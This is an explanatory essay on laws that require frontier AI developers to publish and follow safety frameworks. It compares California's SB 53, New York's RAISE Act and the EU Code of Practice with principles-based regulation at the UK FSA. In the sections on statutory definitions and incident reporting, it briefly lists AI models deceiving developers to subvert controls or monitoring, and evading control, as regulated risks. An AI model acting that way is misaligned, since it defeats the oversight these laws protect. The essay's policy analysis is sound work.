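# Laws that make AI developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks, seen as principles-based regulation

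## Rules, principles and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models, what safeguards it applies and who in the company decides. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have voluntarily published such frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of them deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They differ in where they set danger thresholds, how often they require tests and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some commit the developer to deleting a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), others only to pausing development.

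In 2025 the voluntary practice began to turn into a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September, and New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly the same text, followed in December. Under SB 53 a large developer must "publish and follow" a framework, in the words of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so laws of this type can be called "publish-and-follow laws". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows a similar pattern, except that the developer files its framework with a regulator. In each case public authorities set the aim and the developer writes most of the detail. The UK Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks in a similar way, which it called principles-based regulation, until the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 discredited the approach.

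A publish-and-follow law requires a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, and lets the state penalise a developer that fails to comply. California's SB 53 combines these requirements in a single duty to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) summary of the enacted text. The state's Attorney General enforces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

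The statute lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer decides where to set those thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis *SB 53* that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

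Suppose that an imaginary developer, Northgate, puts this clause in its framework: "Before we release a model, two outside teams will each spend 200 hours trying to obtain instructions for making a pathogen from it. If either team succeeds, we will not release the model until we have repaired the fault and repeated the test." If Northgate then releases a model after a single team has worked on it for 90 hours, it has broken the law, because it has not complied with its own framework. Northgate, not the legislature, chose the two teams and the 200 hours, so a judge would have to look in the framework to find out what Northgate had to do. Now suppose that a rival's framework says only that it "will carry out such testing as it considers appropriate before release". The rival has addressed the same topic, but it could release the same model after the same 90 hours without any obvious breach.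 The two companies therefore owe quite different duties under the same statute.

### Rules and principles

Northgate's clause is a rule, and its rival's is a principle, though a weak one. A rule fixes in advance what conduct the law requires, while a principle states an aim or standard and leaves its application to judgment. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), by the law professor Julia Black, uses the standard example of driving. A requirement to keep below 30 miles an hour leaves a driver less discretion than a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, contrasts a requirement to evaluate systems for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol with a requirement that systems "should be safe and secure".

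The two kinds of norm also differ in who decides what they require, and when. Whoever drafts a speed limit decides the maximum speed in advance. If the law instead requires a "reasonable speed", the driver decides what is reasonable while driving, and a police officer or a judge may later disagree.

Rules give certainty, and an enforcer can check compliance almost mechanically. But the drafter of a rule has to know what conduct is right, and has to rewrite the rule when the technology changes. Rules also encourage people to comply with the letter alone. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) gives a hypothetical example from securities trading, in which a rule requires firms to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The rule's purpose is the fair treatment of customers. A firm can escape the rule by bundling small orders into a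 large one, which is known as creative compliance. A firm that obeys the rule may still harm a customer whose order it would have done better to execute over several days. The drafter can add definitions and exceptions for such cases, but each addition makes the rule harder to apply and tends to open new gaps.

Black's example of a principle, by contrast, requires firms to treat their customers fairly and give proper weight to their customers' interests. Bundling orders no longer helps the firm, and the principle will still apply after many changes in how people trade. The drawback is that the firm and the regulator may disagree about what fairness requires. Schuett and colleagues add that principles are more expensive to enforce, leave room for officials to make arbitrary or biased decisions, and can make it less clear who is accountable, because firms take on part of the responsibility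 for getting things right. Firms may also do more than a principle requires if they are cautious, or less if they are bold.

Black argues that, beyond a certain point, making a norm more precise does not make it more certain. In her view, a norm is certain to the extent that firms, regulators and courts share an understanding of what it means. "Reasonable speed" is fairly certain because drivers and judges have long experience of the same roads. No comparable experience exists for a phrase such as "adequate safeguards against biological misuse", so principles for AI are probably unusually uncertain for now. Yet Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning with principles mainly because of this same lack of knowledge. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new, so a regulator who wrote detailed rules today would probably write bad ones. Both points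 seem correct, and together they imply that neither principles nor detailed rules will work well in this field until somebody builds up the missing experience.

Almost no regime relies only on rules or only on principles. Schuett and colleagues treat the choice as a point on a spectrum and allow it to differ between requirements and change over time. Even the FSA supplemented its eleven principles with several thousand pages of rules and guidance.

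### The rulebook and the regulator

Because most rulebooks are mixtures, one cannot tell much about a regime by counting its principles. Black therefore separates two things that the phrase "principles-based regulation" runs together. Formal principles-based regulation is a matter of what the rulebook looks like: principles have the dominant place in it, the detailed rules flow from them, and officials read the detailed rules in their light. Substantive principles-based regulation is a matter of how the regulator and the firms behave. She lists five marks of it, and a regime may show one of them or all of them:

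- Regulator and firms hold repeated, reasoned conversations about what a norm means in particular circumstances, and they settle disputes by looking to its purpose more than to its exact wording.
- Enforcement responds to the firm's own attitude. Officials negotiate first and reserve harsher measures for firms that do not come round. If officials punished every misjudgment, firms would demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles would wither.
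- Officials attend to outcomes, which they define by quality (acting with integrity, for instance), since firms can game a numerical target.
- Firms take over part of the responsibility for working out what they should do, which calls for different skills among inspectors and compliance staff.
- The regulator deliberately relies on firms' internal systems of management and control, and directs its attention to whether those systems will produce compliance.

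A regime can be principles-based on paper but not in practice, or the reverse. Officials or courts can interpret principles so rigidly that compliance becomes box-ticking. Conversely, the British Columbia Securities Commission obtained a principles-based statute in 2004 that never came into force, but the commission changed its methods of monitoring and enforcement anyway. Black also cites David Kershaw's finding that the accounting provisions relevant to Enron's collapse were almost identical in Britain and the United States, although British regulators had successfully presented theirs as the principled alternative. For the AI laws, this means that the statute alone gives a reader at most half of what is needed to classify the regime.

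### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which it intervenes. Technology-based standards apply when the firm acts, and specify equipment or procedures. Performance-based standards apply to the output and specify a result. Management-based regulation, which relies on the firm's internal management, applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, show that it carries out the plan. Some writers call this meta-regulation. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described its effect as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm.

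In food safety, for example, regulations the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require a meat processor to chart every stage of its production and identify what could contaminate the meat at each. The processor must then identify the critical control points, where it can eliminate or reduce a hazard, and set a limit for each. It must also decide how often to check the limits and what to do when a check fails. The department doesn't set the limits or approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The processor is in breach if its plan falls short of the department's requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

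Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to do relatively well when firms differ greatly and when the regulator has difficulty monitoring outputs. The second condition clearly holds for catastrophic risk from AI. A regulator cannot judge a developer's precautions by a year without a catastrophe, because that could reflect either excellent precautions or luck. The approach's standing weakness is that people disagree about what good management is, especially in a young field.

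SB 53 goes well beyond disclosure because it requires developers to comply with their frameworks. Even its disclosure requirements can be classed as management-based regulation, since Coglianese and Lazer classify such requirements by their purpose. If legislators require disclosure to inform the public, information is the goal and disclosure is not a distinct method of regulating. If they require it to change how managers behave, the law is an elementary form of management-based regulation. The Assembly committee described transparency in SB 53 as "the means of ensuring safety and accountability", which makes the law management-based under this distinction.

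### How far the label fits

Publish-and-follow laws have much in common with principles-based regulation. They set a broad public duty, and the firm works out what it means in practice. Black expressly accepts that firms may write the detailed rules beneath a principle. The laws' design also has two of her five marks of principles-based regulation, since it passes responsibility to the developer and depends on the developer's internal management. SB 53 even requires the framework to describe the governance practices the company uses to ensure it follows the framework.

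The label "principles-based" can also mislead, most obviously because a developer's own framework may consist of quite precise rules. To prove a breach of Northgate's clause, an enforcer would need to count hours and teams, not argue about what is reasonable. The law therefore sets a broad duty and developers fill in the detail, so the trade-off between rules and principles applies to each clause of a framework. In theory, this captures some of the advantages of both forms. The developer's rules can be exact, and they can stay current because the developer may revise them without waiting for the legislature, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The drawback is that developers write the rules that bind them.

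SB 53 also differs from principles-based regulation because it has no equivalent, for AI models, of "treat customers fairly", a standard by which an official can judge a firm's own rules inadequate. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly committee's earlier analysis of SB 53 (July 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe their approach and then follow it. A developer who wrote a weak framework covering all ten topics, and followed it faithfully, would appear to comply. A meat processor, by contrast, breaks the law if its meat is contaminated, whatever its plan provides. The EU's AI Act is closer to principles-based regulation here, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks,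 and an official can measure a framework against that requirement.

The remaining features of substantive principles-based regulation depend on an enforcer who talks to firms and escalates gradually. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe government under management-based regulation as a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to check whether their internal management is adequate. The Assembly committee's summary of SB 53 lists no power to approve a framework or order a better one, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed. By contrast, in the older scheme that John Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, a public agency approves a firm's rules before the state enforces them. California's officials might still informally develop the kind of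 relationship with developers that their counterparts in British Columbia had with securities firms, but the statute does not require it.

SB 53 is thus more accurately described as "management-based." It is "principles-based" only in the loose sense that covers any regime in which firms decide how to meet a general requirement. That is enough to make the FSA's experience relevant, because the FSA also relied on firms to set and police much of their own standard.

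People disagree about whether a law can make AI developers behave more safely than they otherwise would when the developers write most of its requirements themselves. Pessimists expect these laws to fail as the FSA's regime did, because firms will draft and interpret their standards to suit themselves and the enforcer will take them at their word. Schuett and colleagues think general requirements are the right place to start, provided that regulators and third parties oversee compliance closely and governments urgently build the capacity to do so. A more hopeful view, close to the reasoning behind SB 53, is that much of the laws' effect comes from publication, because once a developer has said publicly what it will do, everyone else can hold it to that.

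## What the laws of California, New York and the European Union require

In all three jurisdictions, whether the law applies to a developer depends mainly on how much computing power it uses for training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer", but it has to write a safety framework only if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in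 the two states.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

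- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also does not cover harm that builds up through many small incidents, however large the total.

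The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
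5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, including what triggers a revision;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

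The list covers a wide range of topics but requires little on each. For example, the fifth item, on the use of third parties, does not expressly require a developer to hire any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could perhaps satisfy this item by writing that it relies on its own staff. The text gives some support for a minimum standard. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document. An Attorney General could argue that a page of good intentions is not a framework because it contains no protocols, but that argument would not work against a document whose protocols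 are merely weak.

When a developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was harmed or that the broken commitment was important, but the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. The statute sets no standard for justifying a material change, and it does not expressly delay the change until publication, which may follow up to 30 days later. On a literal reading, Northgate, the imaginary developer that promised 200 hours of testing by each of two outside teams, could cut the figure to 90 hours on Monday, release its model on Tuesday and publish the new clause nearly a month later. The Attorney General might reply that a developer must comply with its published framework, whatever its managers have since decided. The statute does not settle which version binds the developer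 before the new one is published.

The framework describes a developer's general practice. SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, published no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Outsiders can compare this information with the framework. The developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Assessments of risk from internal use stay confidential. The developer sends summaries of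 them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless one is still unlawful. If Northgate released its model after 90 hours of testing by one team and then announced that it had followed its framework, it would probably have broken the law twice, first by cutting the testing short and then by misdescribing it.

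#### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
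- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed certain categories before the bill passed to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. A model that broke into another company's computers would also fall outside the definition if it injured nobody,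 did less than catastrophic damage and did not deceive its own developer. The definition therefore matters for the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The statute has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in the part that protects whistleblowers. There the theft of weights counts even if it results only in damage to property, and the model need not be a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees get special protection, which extends to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not expand the duty to report.

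#### Whistleblowers, penalties and enforcement

A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk from the company's activities, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitably senior colleague. The employee must have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, but need not be right. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees as well as damages, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. If the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed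 to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted in the same way without it.

Contractors lost this protection in the late amendments, and employees in other roles have only the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. Excluding contractors matters more here than in most industries if developers outsource much of their testing, because an outside tester may be the first to see that a company has skipped a step in its framework.

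Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of the framework or of the publication and reporting duties. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and the Act has no rule for counting violations when a breach continues for weeks. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails in its duty to report a critical safety incident faces no civil penalty under that clause. The Act gives no official the power to block a release. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. In the final text, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to coverage, and the legislature has to enact them.

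### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments with the legislature. The amended text became law on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the Act from 2025 can therefore be badly misleading.

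New York's amended RAISE Act omits two provisions that were in the version the legislature first passed. One would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The other would have required developers to state their safety requirements specifically enough for others to tell readily whether they had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know*.

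Instead, the New York State Senate bill *S. 8828* repealed the first text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. Both laws have the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the same ten topics, the same 30-day rule for publishing changes and the same ban on misleading statements. A developer that complies with SB 53 already does most of what New York requires. The differences fall into three groups.

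New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" the topic. In the earlier example, Northgate's rival promised only "such testing as it considers appropriate before release". That clause arguably describes an approach, as California requires, but it is much harder to call it a detailed description of how the company handles the assessment of dangerous capabilities. New York's Attorney General would therefore have a better case that the rival had failed to publish a compliant framework. However, the requirement of detail applies only to the description, so a developer could meet it by describing a lax procedure in detail.

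New York also requires developers to report incidents sooner. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room for argument about how far an internal investigation must get before it counts as a discovery. As in California, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York's officials treat that warning as additional to the 72-hour report. New York does not cover a wider class of incidents than California, however. Under both laws, developers need not report the theft of model weights until it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

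The most important difference from California's law is that New York has an office to administer the Act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the cost of administering the Act. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected.

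This resembles a licence only slightly, in that operating without it is unlawful. The Act does not require the statement to include anything about safety, though DIGIT may require more information. The Act also provides no procedure for refusing or withdrawing registration because a framework is weak.

DIGIT's power to make rules is potentially more important. It may adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. Developers also need its agreement to depart from the three-monthly schedule for summarising the risks of internal use, a choice that California leaves to the developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance asks for these summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. DIGIT could thus learn much more than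 California's officials about what developers do, but it may not be able to tell them what to do. Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act's rulemaking clause mentions only implementation and additional reporting or publication, so requiring such safeguards would probably need new legislation.

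The same article reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the Act takes effect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. The Act does not require such a review or specify what happens if a framework is found inadequate.

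New York's Attorney General may seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first breach of its framework or of its publication or incident-reporting duties, and up to $3 million for each later breach. As in California, only large frontier developers face these penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits whistleblower protection and third-party audits. Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, includes independent audits.

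### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the systemic risks they may pose in the EU, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. It doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

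Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A provider that signs and follows the Code can rely on it to show that it meets the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines on the Act, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that the provider might receive more requests for information and access.

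Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

The Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, contains ten commitments with detailed measures beneath them. A signatory must write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. In the framework the signatory has to set out the criteria by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify them. It cannot choose to ignore the main dangers, because the Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

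- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

For each risk, the signatory must normally define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must then test the model, estimate the risk and allow a safety margin for the limits of its evidence. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the signatory can show that the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or that it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it determines that they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risks again.

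The signatory must normally also send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the results of the assessment, the safeguards and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. California and New York require developers to publish more.

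The Code's reporting duties cover much more than the American definition of a critical safety incident. A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If a developer's model weights were stolen and no one was injured, it would have to tell the AI Office, but neither California nor New York would require a report.

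The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million in California, which is 0.005 percent of revenue.

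The Commission imposes these fines for breaches of the Act, or for defying its requests under the Act, not for breaches of the Code, which is voluntary. A signatory that breaks a promise in its own framework departs from the Code and weakens its evidence that it complied with the Act, but it may still argue that it assessed and mitigated the risks adequately in another way. SB 53 is stricter on this one point, because a California developer that breaks its own rule cannot use that defence.

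| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law fixes | Ten topics; publication; compliance with the framework; incident reports within 15 days | The same ten topics, "in detail"; publication and compliance; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks; for signatories, four specified risks, a process for judging them, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
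| What it leaves to the developer | Danger thresholds, tests, safeguards, and whether to promise to withhold a dangerous model | The same choices, which the developer must describe more fully | The position of the risk tiers and the choice of tests and safeguards, which the developer must justify to the AI Office |
| Who approves or assesses the framework | Nobody approves it; the Attorney General can sue over non-compliance | Nobody approves it; DIGIT and the Binghamton centre are to review frameworks | Nobody approves it in advance; the AI Office receives it and can assess it |
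| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous to release

Suppose Northgate's tests show that its new model can guide a biology graduate with no laboratory experience through most of the steps in making a known pathogen. Someone has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

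In California, Northgate itself decides whether it may release the model, by setting a threshold in its framework. If the framework commits Northgate to withholding any model with this ability, Northgate must withhold it or publicly change the framework. If the threshold is higher, at a model that can guide the graduate through every step, Northgate may release this one. The Attorney General can sue if Northgate ignores its threshold or misleads the public about the risk, and a judge may then have to interpret the framework, but neither can reject the threshold itself as too high.

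The answer in New York is almost the same. Northgate has to explain its threshold more fully, and DIGIT and the Binghamton evaluators may tell it they disagree, but the Act does not let them substitute their own. Under the version the legislature first passed, if the Attorney General had sued, a court would have had to decide whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk. Northgate could have lost even if it had followed its own protocol exactly. The amendments of March 2026 moved this decision from the courts to the developer.

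In the EU, Northgate again makes the first decision. If it has signed the Code, it must place the model in one of its risk tiers, leave a safety margin, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and send the explanation to the AI Office. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, and its judgment stands if the AI Office does nothing. But the Commission can reject that judgment on its merits. If it evaluates the model and concludes that Northgate has not adequately mitigated the risk, it can require Northgate to add safeguards or take the model off the market. Northgate can then challenge the decision before the EU's courts. If Northgate has not signed the Code, it has more freedom in how it decides, but the Commission has the same powers to overrule it.

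California's regime is the closest of the three to pure principles, if that means leaving the firm to work out what to do. New York's is only a little further away, though DIGIT could widen the gap by using its rulemaking power. The EU's regime is by far the most detailed. It is also the only one with a general safety standard that an official can apply against a developer's own choices, so on paper it is the closest to what Black calls formal principles-based regulation.

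## The rise and fall of principles-based regulation at the UK Financial Services Authority

The British government created the FSA in 1997 to replace the separate regulators for banks, insurers and securities firms. It received its full powers in December 2001 under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which set it four objectives: to maintain confidence in the markets, promote public understanding of the financial system, protect consumers to an appropriate degree and fight financial crime. The FSA could write binding rules, examine firms and fine them, which made it a much stronger enforcer than California's Attorney General is under SB 53.

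### Eleven Principles and a long handbook

The FSA set out eleven Principles for Businesses at the start of its handbook. The first five required a firm to act with integrity, to use skill, care and diligence, to organise its affairs responsibly with adequate systems for managing risk, to keep adequate financial resources and to observe proper standards of market conduct. The next five required it to treat customers fairly, communicate clearly with them, manage conflicts of interest, take care that its advice suited them and protect any assets it held for them. The last required it to be open and cooperative with its regulators.

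British regulators had been writing principles of this kind since 1990, as Black, Hopper and Band note in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (2007). A firm breached a Principle only if it was at fault, and only the FSA could act on a breach, because customers could not sue over it. Thousands of accompanying pages explained what the Principles meant in particular situations. In its early years the FSA assured firms that it would rarely punish anyone for breaching only a Principle, but by 2007 had withdrawn this assurance. According to Black, who used the FSA's annual reports, 30 percent of enforcement actions in 2006/07 and 44 percent in 2007/08 rested solely on Principles.

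Some of the detailed rules left nearly everything to the firm. On conflicts of interest, for example, the FSA required a firm to review its business, work out where conflicts could arise and adopt its own policy for managing them. It gave firms guidance on what the policy should typically include. Black and colleagues class this requirement as management-based regulation, and it is the part of the handbook that most resembles SB 53.

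### The 2007 paper

In April 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely much more on the Principles and less on the rules beneath them. It published a paper, *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, on the day of a conference with leaders of the industry, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). The FSA gave four main reasons for the change:

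- Detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct in several areas, such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public.
- Regulation that specifies outcomes adapts better to a fast-changing market than regulation that prescribes procedures.
- Senior managers and small firms can understand principles far more easily than a mass of detailed requirements.
- A large volume of rules encourages firms to attend to the letter of the rules and neglect their purpose.

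All four reasons concern the form of the norms, not how an official would find out that a firm had misjudged what a Principle required.

The FSA planned to reassess 80 percent of its rules by the end of 2008, Compliance Week reported. It cut the rulebook on how firms deal with customers to about half its former length, according to Investment Executive, keeping detail where European directives required it or where nothing else would protect consumers. On money laundering, it reduced its own rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group. It also began to "confirm" guidance that trade associations had written. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could cite that in its defence, and the FSA promised not to treat a departure from the guidance as evidence of a breach.

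Firms could also benefit from doing more to regulate themselves. Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise* explained that firms the FSA considered well controlled and well managed could hope for lighter supervision and perhaps lower capital requirements. The offer made sense only if officials could tell which firms were well managed. The National Audit Office (2007), which audits public bodies in Britain, observed that the new approach gave FSA staff more responsibility for making judgments and that they would need the skills to do so. The FSA had set aside an extra £50 million over three years to improve the organisation, including staff training.

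### How the FSA supervised banks

Many of the rules that the FSA cut concerned dealings with customers. Detailed rules continued to govern banks' capital throughout. The way the FSA supervised banks mattered more for them than the rule cuts did, and it allocated its supervisors' limited time according to risk.

Under a system called ARROW, officials scored each firm on how much harm it could do to the FSA's objectives and how likely that harm was. Small firms with low scores seldom saw an official. A supervisory team carried out a full review of each large firm at least every three years and presented the findings to an internal panel. The team then normally gave the firm a "risk mitigation programme", a list of weaknesses to correct. Between reviews, the team was to supervise the most important firms on a "close and continuous" basis, meeting them regularly and reassessing their risks as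 new issues arose.

According to *The Turner Review*, which the FSA's chairman Adair Turner published in March 2009, the FSA had believed that markets mostly correct themselves and discipline firms more effectively than a regulator can. It had also believed that a firm's managers and directors understand its risks better than any official, and will strike a sensible balance between risk and return as long as they have suitable systems, procedures and staff. Supervisors therefore concentrated on how a bank organised itself and reported its risks, and did not generally challenge its business model. When a bank proposed someone for a senior post in risk management, the FSA checked the candidate's record for dishonesty but left the bank to judge technical competence.

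Suppose a bank plans to double its lending in three years, using money it must repay every three months. A supervisor taking this approach would ask whether the directors had approved the plan, whether the bank had a risk committee and whether the treasurer reported to it. If all three were true, the supervisor would have little reason to ask whether the plan was reckless. An official overseeing an AI developer would make the same omission by checking that the company had a committee to approve releases, but not whether the committee's danger threshold was sensible.

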